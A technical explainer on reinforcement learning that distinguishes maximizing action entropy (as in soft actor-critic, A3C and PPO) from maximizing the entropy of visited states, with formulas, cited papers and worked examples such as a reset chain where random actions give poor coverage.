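# Entropy over actions and entropy over visited states: two different objectives

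## Agents, actions and visited states: the basic quantities

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of possibilities. Researchers use the label "maximum entropy" for two different reinforcement learning designs. In one, the agent earns extra reward for choosing its actions at random. In the other, the agent tries to spend its time evenly over all the situations in its environment. An agent can succeed at either objective without succeeding at the other, and this section defines the basic quantities that help explain why.

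### The environment and the policy

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability distribution for the first state. It also has a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state for each current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, regardless of how the agent got there. An environment is deterministic if every action in every state has exactly one possible result, as in an ordinary maze. A maze with a slippery floor is stochastic, since the same step from the same place can end in different places.

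A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state. A random policy assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in state $s$ and samples an action from those probabilities. The extreme case is the uniform-random policy, which makes all available actions equally likely in every state.

Policies also differ in what information they may use. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, start with the most general kind, which can depend on the entire history of states, actions and rewards. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and follows the same rule at every time step. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an intermediate kind for tasks of fixed length, which can also depend on the time step, since it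 can be sensible to act differently with three moves left than with three hundred. Hazan and colleagues also use mixtures, where the agent picks one of several stationary policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. The agent has to remember which policy it picked, so in general no stationary policy produces the same distribution of runs.

A run, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions that results when an agent follows its policy. The probability of a run is the probability of its first state multiplied, at each step, by the probability of the chosen action and the probability of the next state. The policy determines the action probabilities, and the environment the rest.

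The agent ordinarily maximizes its expected total reward. If a run never ends, that total could be infinite, so most formulations multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. As a rule of thumb, the agent plans over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 in this example.

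### Entropy in bits

Shannon entropy turns the spread of a probability distribution $p$ into a single number:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

An option with probability $p(x)$ carries $\log_2 (1/p(x))$ bits of surprise when it comes up, and the entropy is the average surprise. (Options with probability zero contribute nothing.)

In a fair choice among four options, each has probability 1/4 and a surprise of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The average surprise is therefore 2 bits, which is also the number of yes/no questions needed to find out which option came up. If three options have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, their surprises are 1, 2 and 2 bits, and the weighted average is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 = 1.5$ bits. Three equally likely options would give $\log_2 3$, or about 1.585 bits, the maximum for three options. In general, the average surprise for $n$ options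 ranges from zero, when one option is certain, to $\log_2 n$, when all are equally likely.

Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which changes the unit from bits to nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) but doesn't affect comparisons. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, an integral replaces the sum. The entropy can then be negative, and a single value means little unless it is compared with another.

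### Where the agent spends its time

Once the policy is fixed, each time step has its own probabilities of finding the agent in this state or that one. These make up the per-step state distribution. Averaging it over time steps gives the visitation distribution $d_\pi$, the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in each state. Hazan and colleagues weight early steps more heavily, by the discount factor; counting from step zero, that is

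$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s)$$

One can also weight all steps of a finite run equally, or take the limit of that average as runs grow longer. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, prefer the long-run average for exploration, arguing that an agent meant to see the whole environment should also visit states beyond the horizon that a discount factor imposes.

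The entropy of the visitation distribution depends on how visits are averaged over time. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and the agent starts in A and changes room at every step. In the long run it spends half its time in each, so the visitation distribution has an entropy of 1 bit. With discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, the share of A is $1/(1+\gamma)$, about 53%. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it is two thirds, and the entropy drops to 0.92 bits, although the agent's behaviour is the same. The per-step state distribution always has zero entropy, because the time step determines which room the agent is in.

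A second agent tosses a coin at the start to decide which room to begin in, and never leaves it. Its visitation distribution is again half and half, because the distribution averages over runs as well as time steps, but the agent visits only one room in each run. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a three-state environment in which every policy that maximizes the entropy of the discounted visitation distribution goes to a random state and stays there, passing up another action that would have revealed the one unknown fact about the environment. The two agents differ in single-run state entropy, which is the entropy of the visit frequencies within each run, averaged over runs. Over a long run, it is 1 bit for the room-changer and zero for the coin-tosser.

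### The two objectives

Both objectives apply the same entropy formula, to different distributions. An agent that maximizes action entropy seeks a policy whose choice of action is as unpredictable as possible, on average over the states it visits, and usually seeks reward at the same time. An agent that maximizes state-visitation entropy seeks a policy whose visitation distribution is as even as possible. In symbols, the quantities are

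$$\text{action entropy} = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)), \qquad \text{state-visitation entropy} = H(d_\pi)$$

A night guard works in a building with eight rooms. On Monday the guard stays in the office all night and picks one of four radio stations at random every minute. The action entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four options, and the entropy over rooms is zero. On Tuesday the guard repeats a fixed round through all eight rooms, spending one minute in each. The action entropy is now zero because every move is predictable from the round, and the entropy over rooms is 3 bits, the maximum for eight rooms.

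The example depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes the radio station as well as the room, there are 32 states, and Monday's guard covers four of them evenly, which gives an entropy of 2 bits over visited states. The guard behaves the same way under either description. Coverage means how many of the reachable states an agent visits in a given time and how evenly, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without the list of states.

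### How one name came to cover both

The name "maximum entropy" entered the field through inverse reinforcement learning, a problem unrelated to exploration. In this problem, an observer watches someone act and tries to infer the reward that person is pursuing. Many reward functions, and many probability distributions over behaviour, fit the same observations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves this ambiguity with a principle from statistics. It chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among all those consistent with the data, because that distribution adds no preferences beyond those needed to fit the data. The paper applies the method to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to infer what they cared about in a route.

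The entropy in that paper is trajectory entropy, computed over whole routes rather than single choices. One of the paper's examples has three equally good routes from A to B. A model that works junction by junction gives one route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, because those two share the first stretch of road. This is the 1.5-bit distribution worked out above. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, for 1.585 bits, so at the first fork the driver must take the shared road twice as often as the other road. Even on a fixed road network, maximising entropy over routes is different from choosing evenly at every junction.

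Two years later, *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) applied entropy to actions. It sums the entropy of each action given only what has happened so far, because a person in a stochastic environment cannot know in advance how a move will turn out, and a model of that person should not assume such knowledge. Gleave and Toyer show that, apart from uncertainty about the starting state, trajectory entropy is the sum of transition entropy, which comes from the environment, and causal entropy, which comes from the agent's choices. Maximizing the whole sum would favour actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes, so the 2010 method maximizes only the causal entropy. In a deterministic environment the transition entropy is zero, and the method coincides with the earlier one. The 2010 paper justifies its method mainly on the grounds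 that the resulting model has the smallest worst-case prediction error on a logarithmic score, which does not guarantee anything about how many states an agent will visit.

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies with neural networks, used action entropy for a different purpose, to encourage exploration. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added the policy's entropy to the training objective and reported that this improved exploration by keeping the policy from settling too early on poor deterministic behavior. They trace the technique to work by Williams and Peng in 1991. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, built a widely used algorithm on the framework they credit to Ziebart, in which an agent pursues reward "while acting as randomly as possible". They list the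 incentive to explore more widely as one of its advantages.

In the same year, Hazan and colleagues asked what an agent should learn when there is no reward. They proposed learning a policy that makes the distribution over visited states as uniform as possible, and gave an algorithm with guarantees for finding one. They called this a maximum-entropy exploration policy, or "max-ent policy" for short. Two lines of work now had nearly the same name, and exploration was a claimed benefit of both.

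The terminology still overlaps. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) classifies action-entropy methods as "maximum-entropy based exploration". In a single paper, Adamczyk and colleagues use "maximum entropy exploration" for visiting state-action pairs evenly and "MaxEnt RL" for the bonus on random action choice. "Exploration" is also ambiguous. Viteri and colleagues use it to mean gathering evidence about which environment the agent is in. The agent that picks a state at random and stays there visits states evenly on average across runs, but it can gather little of this evidence in any one run.

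Several papers distinguish the two entropies explicitly. *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization* (2019) says they induce "two very different kinds of random exploration". In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) write that action entropy typically scatters an agent's behaviour around one dominant route, while state entropy can spread its visits over several good ones. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) is careful to limit its claims to the randomness of the policy. It measures the entropy of visited states separately, finds no consistent improvement over soft actor-critic on that measure, and leaves the question of coverage open.

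Taricco (2026) makes the broadest statement in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review in the journal *Entropy*, writing that entropy in this field "is not a single operational object". Taricco separates the entropy of actions, of trajectories and of occupancies (visits to state-action pairs), among others, and calls them mathematically related but not interchangeable. The distinction helps a designer or assessor determine which of these entropies an agent maximizes, whether increasing one will also increase another in the agent's environment, what to measure to check this, and whether any of them supports a claim that the agent keeps its options open.

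## How to tell which entropy an objective maximizes

A method's name is not a reliable guide to which entropy it maximizes, so a designer or assessor has to read the formula. Every entropy formula contains a logarithm, and the reader can identify the entropy by checking three things about that logarithm.

1. Find the logarithm. The symbol $H$ always contains one, and so does a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.
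2. See which distribution is inside it. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ means action entropy, the visitation distribution $d_\pi(s)$ means state-visitation entropy, and the probability of a whole run means trajectory entropy.
3. See which averages over time and over runs come before the logarithm and which come after. The order changes the quantity.

The second check helps readers avoid mistaking action entropy for a measure of coverage. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that adjusts "the expected entropy over the visited states". The distribution inside the logarithm is the policy, and the visited states only determine which action choices enter the average, so the night guard who stays in the office and picks radio stations at random gets the highest possible score.

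An entropy bonus can also be written as a divergence penalty. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, subtract a penalty for the divergence between the agent's policy and a reference policy. If the reference is uniform over $n$ actions, the divergence equals $\log n - H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$, so subtracting it is equivalent to adding a bonus for action entropy, up to a constant.

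Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures*, give a template that covers most of these methods. The agent receives an extra reward

$$R^{\text{int}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q^\pi(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\log q^*(z) - \log q^\pi(z \mid s,a)\right]$$

Here $z$ is whatever the designer wants to spread out, $q^\pi$ is its distribution under the current policy, and $q^*$ is a target distribution, usually uniform. If $z$ is an action and $q^\pi$ is the policy, we get the soft actor-critic bonus, and if $z$ is a state and $q^\pi$ is the visitation distribution, we get the objective of Hazan and colleagues. Bolland and colleagues say that the action version rewards only random actions and ignores how the policy affects which states the agent visits.

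### Soft actor-critic, step by step

Haarnoja and colleagues define the objective of soft actor-critic as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\rho_\pi}\left[\,r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\,\right]$$

where $\rho_\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy produces. The weight $\alpha$ of the entropy bonus has the name "temperature"; as it approaches zero, the agent goes back to pursuing reward alone. The logarithm inside $H$ applies to $\pi(a \mid s_t)$, and all averaging over time and runs happens afterwards. Over a run of $T$ steps, the bonus adds up to $\alpha T$ times the action entropy.

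The agent needs to estimate how much reward and entropy each action will eventually bring. The soft Bellman equation does this recursively, by expressing the value of the present in terms of the value of the next step:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. $V(s)$, the soft value, is the value of being in $s$ before choosing an action. Since the average of $-\log\pi(a \mid s)$ is the entropy of the choice in $s$, the soft value is the average of $Q$ plus $\alpha$ times that entropy. As *Mind Your Entropy* points out, $Q$ includes rewards from the current step onward but entropy only from the next step onward, because it takes the current action as given. With finitely many actions, applying the equation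 repeatedly to any initial guess for $Q$ converges to the correct values for the policy.

The algorithm then improves the policy. If it can represent any distribution over actions, the new policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s,a')/\alpha)}$$

Suppose two actions have values 1 and 0. The agent picks the better one 73% of the time at $\alpha = 1$, 52% at $\alpha = 10$, and over 99.99% at $\alpha = 0.1$. If the chosen type of policy cannot match the formula exactly, the algorithm uses the closest policy of that type, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating the two steps leads to the best policy of the chosen type, again for finitely many actions.

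For large problems, neural networks approximate both steps. The networks learn from a replay pool, a store of past experience, so the states in each training batch come partly from earlier policies. The average entropy over such a batch therefore measures the randomness of the current policy's choices in states it may no longer visit.

### Tuning the temperature

A good value of $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the rewards, which varies between tasks and changes as the agent improves. The follow-up paper by Haarnoja and colleagues therefore states the problem differently. The agent maximizes reward alone, subject to a minimum average entropy $\bar H$ at each time step. The temperature acts as the price of violating this minimum, and the algorithm adjusts it by minimizing

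$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{a_t\sim\pi}\left[-\alpha\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha\bar H\right]$$

If the policy is less random than the target, $\alpha$ rises and randomness becomes more valuable. If it is more random, $\alpha$ falls.

By default, the target is minus one nat for each dimension of the action, for example $-6$ for a simulated robot called HalfCheetah. Entropy can be negative here because the actions are continuous. Each component of an action lies between $-1$ and $1$, and choosing it uniformly from an interval of length $1/e \approx 0.37$, about 18% of that range, would give an entropy of $-1$ nat. In this version the agent does not make its actions as random as it can. Haarnoja and colleagues expect its entropy to end up at the target, which is the minimum allowed, because the policy that earns the most reward in a fully observed environment is deterministic. The action entropy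 of a trained agent then mostly reflects the target its designer chose.

This tuning constrains the average entropy over states. Haarnoja and colleagues chose an average so that the policy could stay random where the best action is uncertain and become more deterministic where it is clear. *Mind Your Entropy* therefore overstates the restriction when it criticizes the tuning for demanding the same randomness in every state. *Mind Your Entropy* also objects that the tuning uses only the entropy at one time step and ignores the entropy that accumulates later, and this criticism follows from the formula.

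### What the authors claim for exploration

Both soft actor-critic papers list the same advantages for the objective. It gives the policy an incentive to "explore more widely, while giving up on clearly unpromising avenues", and it lets the policy keep several near-optimal ways of acting, with equal probability for actions that seem equally attractive. The original paper attributes the observation of improved exploration to earlier work and reports faster learning in its own experiments, while the follow-up reports improved exploration as its own observation.

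These claims are about exploring to find reward. An agent that keeps trying different actions can find rewards that a deterministic agent would miss, but an agent that gives up on unpromising avenues does not cover its environment evenly. The follow-up's experiments measure reward on simulated robots, how well a real four-legged robot walks, and how accurately a robotic hand turns a valve, but not how many states the agents visited.

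The claim about several ways of acting also needs qualifying for the practical algorithm, which draws each action from a Gaussian, a bell curve with a single peak, and then squeezes the result into the permitted range. In general, such a policy cannot give equal weight to two good actions while avoiding the bad ones between them. Haarnoja and colleagues point to richer types of policy for distributions with several peaks.

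### The one-step bonus in A3C and PPO

Taricco lists soft actor-critic and PPO's entropy bonus under action entropy. Both have the policy inside the logarithm, but they differ in how far ahead the agent accounts for entropy.

A3C, the algorithm of Mnih and colleagues, changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,(R_t - V(s_t)) + \beta\,\nabla_\theta H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))$$

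The first term makes an action more likely if the return $R_t$ that followed it exceeded the expected value $V(s_t)$. Both quantities include only rewards. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, makes the choice of action in the current state more random.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) has the same division. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) add the policy's entropy in the current state to the training objective, but compute the benefit of each action from rewards alone. This entropy bonus is optional, and they left it out of their tests on simulated robots, so an algorithm called PPO may not maximize entropy at all. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) still presents the bonus as a separate term that encourages exploration.

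*Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) distinguishes soft methods, which include future entropy in their value estimates, from the standard method with an entropy bonus, which leaves it out.

For example, an agent stands at a fork in an environment without rewards. The left path leads to a corridor where it has one available action, and the right path leads to a room where it has four. The run ends after one action in either place.

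With the one-step bonus, both branches have a return of zero, so only the local bonus affects the choice at the fork, and the agent takes each branch half the time. Its expected action entropy over the run is 2 bits: 1 bit at the fork plus half of the 2 bits in the room. The soft Bellman equation, without discounting, gives the room a soft value of $\alpha\ln 4$ and the corridor a value of zero. The policy formula then makes the right branch four times as likely as the left. The entropy at the fork falls to 0.72 bits, but the agent now enters the room 80% of the time, which contributes 1.6 bits on average. The total is 2.32 bits, the maximum for this environment.

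### Where the averaging takes place

For entropies over visited states, the third check matters most. Let $d_t$ be the state distribution at time $t$ in runs of $T$ steps. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, sort earlier work by how it combines these distributions over time.

Tarbouriech and Lazaric used the discounted version in 2019, as did Hazan and colleagues. Mutti and Restelli used the long-run version in 2020, and Adamczyk and colleagues later used it for state-action pairs. Lee and colleagues used the finite-horizon version, $\frac1T\sum_t d_t$, in 2019, as did Mutti and colleagues in 2021. All three versions average over both time and runs before taking the logarithm, so each is a form of state-visitation entropy.

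Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, instead use "visitation entropy" for a sum of per-step entropies, $\sum_t H(d_t)$, computed over state-action pairs. They average over runs before taking the logarithm and sum over time steps afterward. A policy scores well if the agent's position is hard to predict at every step. They consider this definition more appropriate when the environment's transition rule changes from step to step. In their experiments the rule stays the same, so they use the definition of Hazan and colleagues.

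Mutti and colleagues propose single-run state entropy, which reverses the order. It averages over time within each run to get the run's visit frequencies $d_{\text{run}}$, takes the logarithm of these frequencies, and then averages over runs.

The room-changer and the coin-tosser from the two-room example show how much the order matters. Over runs with an even number of steps, the results are:

| Quantity | Room-changer | Coin-tosser |
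|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average over time and runs | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Per-step entropy, averaged over time | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Single-run state entropy | 1 bit | 0 bits |

If both averages come after the logarithm, the entropy is always zero, because the agent is in exactly one state at a given step of a given run.

Single-run entropy can never exceed the entropy of the average. The reason is Jensen's inequality, which concerns concave functions, those whose graph bends downwards. For such a function, the value at an average is at least the average of the values. Entropy is concave, and the finite-horizon visitation distribution $d$ is the average of $d_{\text{run}}$ over runs. Therefore

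$$H(d) = H\left(\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{run}}]\right) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[H(d_{\text{run}})\right]$$

Because $d$ is the average of the $d_{\text{run}}$, $H(d)$ equals $-\mathbb{E}\sum_s d_{\text{run}}(s)\log d(s)$. Subtracting the average single-run entropy leaves $\mathbb{E}\sum_s d_{\text{run}}(s)\log\frac{d_{\text{run}}(s)}{d(s)}$, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the individual runs from the overall average. This gap is zero only if all runs have the same visit frequencies. For the coin-tosser it is 1 bit, which is all of $H(d)$. The same argument, with time steps in place of runs, shows that the average per-step entropy cannot exceed $H(d)$ either.

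Mutti and colleagues illustrate the practical consequence with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to go around both. Without memory, the agent has to choose a room at random each time it is in the middle. If both rooms are equally likely, it goes around the same room twice in half of its runs, although its visits averaged over many runs are split evenly between the rooms. An agent that remembers where it has been can visit both rooms every time.

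### Splitting the entropy of state-action pairs

Some objectives spread out pairs of states and actions, which mixes the two entropies. They are easy to separate. For a stationary policy, the share of time spent on a pair is $d(s,a) = d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$H(d(s,a)) = -\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\left[\log d(s) + \log\pi(a \mid s)\right] = H(d) + \sum_s d(s)\,H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$$

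The entropy of the pairs is the state-visitation entropy plus the average action entropy.

Suppose an agent visits two states equally often. In the first, it chooses between two actions with equal probability, and in the second, it always takes the same action. The state-visitation entropy is 1 bit. The action entropy is 1 bit in the first state and 0 in the second, so it averages 0.5 bits. By the identity, the entropy of the state-action pairs is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ bits. Computing it directly from the pairs' probabilities, which are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, also gives 1.5 bits.

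A rise in pair entropy may therefore come entirely from more random actions. A value close to the maximum is more informative because it puts a lower bound on state-visitation entropy. With $S$ states and $A$ actions in each, the maximum is $\log S + \log A$. State-visitation entropy contributes at most $\log S$, and action entropy at most $\log A$. If pair entropy is 0.1 bits below its maximum, state-visitation entropy is at most 0.1 bits below $\log S$.

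The identity can mislead when the agent has memory. Suppose an agent alternates between left and right each time it returns to a state. It takes each action half the time in that state, so the pair entropy includes a bit of apparent randomness, even though every action is predictable from the history.

### Variety of paths and variety of places

Trajectory entropy splits in a similar way. The probability $q$ of a run is a product, so its negative logarithm is a sum, and averaging over runs gives

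$$H(q) = H(s_0) + \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right] + \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[H(P(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t))\right]$$

where $P$ is the transition rule and the last sum stops at the final state of the run. Tiapkin and colleagues prove this for a fixed starting state, which makes the first term zero. The second term is the summed action entropy. The third is environment noise, the uncertainty about the next state that remains once both the state and the action are known. (Gleave and Toyer call this noise transition entropy. From here on, "transition entropy" has a broader meaning: the entropy of the next state given only the current state and the policy, so that random actions can contribute too.)

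In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, only the action term remains. An agent that maximizes undiscounted action entropy, with no reward, then also maximizes trajectory entropy, making its paths as varied as possible. The fork example has five possible paths, one on the left and four on the right. The soft policy gives each a probability of 20%, so its total entropy is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits.

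In a deterministic environment where every state offers the same number of actions, $A$, the uniform-random policy maximizes trajectory entropy. Tiapkin and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the last step, where a uniform choice gives the maximum entropy, $\log A$. At the step before, all actions lead to states with the same future entropy, so a uniform choice is again best. The same argument applies to every earlier step.

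Varied paths can end in the same few places. Suppose an agent takes ten steps along a line, each to the left or the right. The uniform-random policy makes all 1,024 paths equally likely, so the trajectory entropy is 10 bits, the maximum. But 252 of those paths end where they began, and only one ends ten steps to the right. The entropy of the final position is therefore about 2.7 bits, while an even spread over the 11 possible positions would give 3.46 bits.

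Another policy achieves that even spread. After $t$ steps, of which $r$ went right, it goes right with probability $(r+1)/(t+2)$, so it tends to continue in the direction it has mostly taken. All 11 final positions are then equally likely, but this requires less varied paths, so the trajectory entropy falls to about 8.4 bits.

Tiapkin and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with a chain of 31 states. The agent starts in the middle, each run lasts 20 steps, and each move has a 10% chance of going the wrong way. The policy with the highest trajectory entropy was almost the same as the uniform-random policy. The policy with the highest state-action visitation entropy visited the states most evenly.

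They also prove that trajectory entropy is never greater than the sum of the per-step entropies of state-action pairs. Substituting the two identities into this inequality cancels the summed action entropy. The per-step state entropies must then add up to at least the starting-state entropy plus the environment noise. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, this lower bound is zero, so varied paths don't guarantee any spread over states. The guard with the radio reaches the bound, adding 2 bits of trajectory entropy every minute without leaving the office.

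The term "trajectory entropy" does not always mean the entropy of the whole trajectory. *Mind Your Entropy* uses it for a discounted sum of action entropies, which leaves out randomness in the starting state and the environment and gives later steps less weight. This sum equals the entropy of the whole trajectory only when there is no discounting, the environment is deterministic, and the starting state is fixed.

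### Which objectives an ordinary reward can express

An ordinary reward $r(s,a)$ depends on the state and the action, and does not change with the policy. For any such reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, so no ordinary reward can make a random policy the only optimal one.

The action-entropy bonus in a state depends only on the policy's distribution over actions in that state. If we treat choosing that distribution as the agent's move, the distribution's entropy is an ordinary reward for the move. This is why a Bellman equation works for soft actor-critic.

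State-visitation entropy is harder to optimize. The natural reward for visiting a state is $-\log d_\pi(s)$, which is large for rarely visited states, but this reward changes whenever the policy changes in any state, so optimizing the entropy requires special algorithms. Single-run entropy avoids this problem if the state includes a record of past visits, because the agent can then receive the entropy of its visit frequencies as a reward at the end of the run. However, including this record makes the set of states much larger.

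| Objective | Formula | What it spreads out | Can an ordinary reward express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy, as in soft actor-critic | $\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))]$ | Action choices, including those in future states | Only if the agent's move is the choice of a distribution |
| One-step bonus, as in A3C and PPO | $\beta\,\nabla_\theta H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))$, added to the policy update | The action choice in the current state | No; it is a term in the update and does not enter the return |
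| State-visitation entropy | $H(d)$, with $d$ discounted, long-run or finite-horizon | Places, over time and runs together | No; the reward $-\log d(s)$ changes with the policy |
| Sum of per-step entropies | $\sum_t H(d_t)$ | Places at each time step, across runs | No; the reward $-\log d_t(s)$ changes with the policy |
| Single-run state entropy | $\mathbb{E}[H(d_{\text{run}})]$ | Places within each run | Yes, if the state records past visits |
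| State-action entropy | $H(d(s,a))$ | Pairs of places and actions | No; the reward $-\log d(s,a)$ changes with the policy |
| Trajectory entropy | $H(q)$ | Whole paths, including environment noise | The noise term, yes; the action term, only as in the first row |

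## When random actions give poor coverage

In the fork example, the soft actor-critic objective steered the agent toward the room because the room offered four actions and the corridor only one. If every state offers the same number of actions, this effect disappears. Without reward, the best policy is then to choose actions uniformly at random in every state, and how much of the environment the agent covers depends entirely on where those actions lead.

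### Without reward, uniform choice is optimal

Suppose that all rewards are zero, runs never end, and every state offers the same number of actions, $A$. In its discounted form, the objective of Haarnoja and colleagues reduces to

$$J(\pi) = \alpha\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right]$$

The entropy of a choice among $A$ actions is at most $\log A$, and only the uniform choice reaches that value. No policy can therefore score more than

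$$\alpha\log A\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{\alpha\log A}{1-\gamma}$$

The uniform-random policy collects $\log A$ at every step, wherever it is, so it reaches this bound. A policy that favours some action in a state it actually visits scores strictly less. The transition rule plays no part in the argument, so the result holds for any dynamics, deterministic or stochastic. (The similar result of Tiapkin and colleagues for trajectory entropy needs a deterministic environment, because trajectory entropy also counts environment noise.)

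The soft Bellman equation looks ahead, but it doesn't favour actions that lead somewhere new, because the future entropy bonus is the same from every state. The soft value is $\alpha\log A/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere, or about $69\alpha$ with two actions and $\gamma = 0.99$. Every action therefore has the same value $Q$, whether it leads to unvisited states or back to the start, and the policy formula gives each action a probability of $1/A$.

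The proof also covers constant rewards and runs of fixed length. It requires the same number of actions in every state and runs that cannot end early, because otherwise some states would allow more future entropy than others. With automatic temperature tuning and no reward, every policy that meets the minimum entropy is equally good, so the uniform-random policy is one of many optima, and the objective does not favor those with better coverage.

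A task that gives reward only at a distant goal puts the agent in the same position as an environment without reward, because the agent receives no reward until it first reaches the goal.

### A chain that resets

Take a chain of $N$ states, numbered 1 to $N$, with two actions in each. "Forward" moves the agent to the next state, or from state $N$ back to state 1. "Reset" moves it to state 1 from any state.

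Under the uniform-random policy, the agent can enter state $i+1$ only from state $i$, and it does so half the time. In the long run, each state therefore gets half the visits of the one before:

$$d(i) = \frac{2^{-i}}{1-2^{-N}}$$

The agent spends about half of its time steps in state 1, a quarter in state 2, and an eighth in state 3. For $N = 16$, it is in the last state for one step in 65,535 on average. The entropy of this distribution is just under 2 bits, about what it would be if the agent divided its time evenly among four states. Dividing it evenly among all 16 would give 4 bits. The action entropy is 1 bit at every step, the maximum for two actions.

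To reach the last state from the first, the agent needs 15 forward moves in a row. Let $E_k$ be the average number of steps it takes to make $k$ forward moves in a row. The agent first needs $k-1$ in a row, then takes one more step, and half the time that step sends it back to the beginning. So $E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + \tfrac12 E_k$, which gives $E_k = 2^{k+1} - 2$. For $k = 15$ this is 65,534 steps. An agent that always moves forward arrives in 15 steps and visits all the states equally often, even though its action entropy is zero.

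| States | Action entropy | State-visitation entropy | Largest possible | Average steps to the last state | Steps if always moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 bit | 1.64 bits | 2 bits | 14 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 bit | 1.96 bits | 3 bits | 254 | 7 |
| 16 | 1 bit | just under 2 bits | 4 bits | 65,534 | 15 |
| 32 | 1 bit | just under 2 bits | 5 bits | about 4.3 billion | 31 |

On the reset chain, maximizing action entropy keeps state-visitation entropy below 2 bits however long the chain is, while the largest possible value, $\log_2 N$, grows without limit. The gap between the two exceeds $\log_2 N - 2$ bits, and the fraction of the maximum achieved falls toward zero as the chain grows. Maximizing action entropy therefore can't guarantee, in general, any fixed positive fraction of the best state-visitation entropy, or a result within any fixed number of bits of it.

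Longer runs don't help, because these are already long-run shares. If runs start in state 1, discounting makes coverage worse, because each state's share is $\gamma/2$ times the previous state's share instead of half of it.

*When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) uses nearly the same chain to show that a well-connected environment can still be hard to explore at random. An environment's diameter is the longest expected travel time between any two states when the agent takes the best route. Several algorithms that plan their exploration have guarantees for environments with finite diameter. The 16-state chain has a diameter of only 15 steps, but the time random exploration needs grows exponentially with the chain's length.

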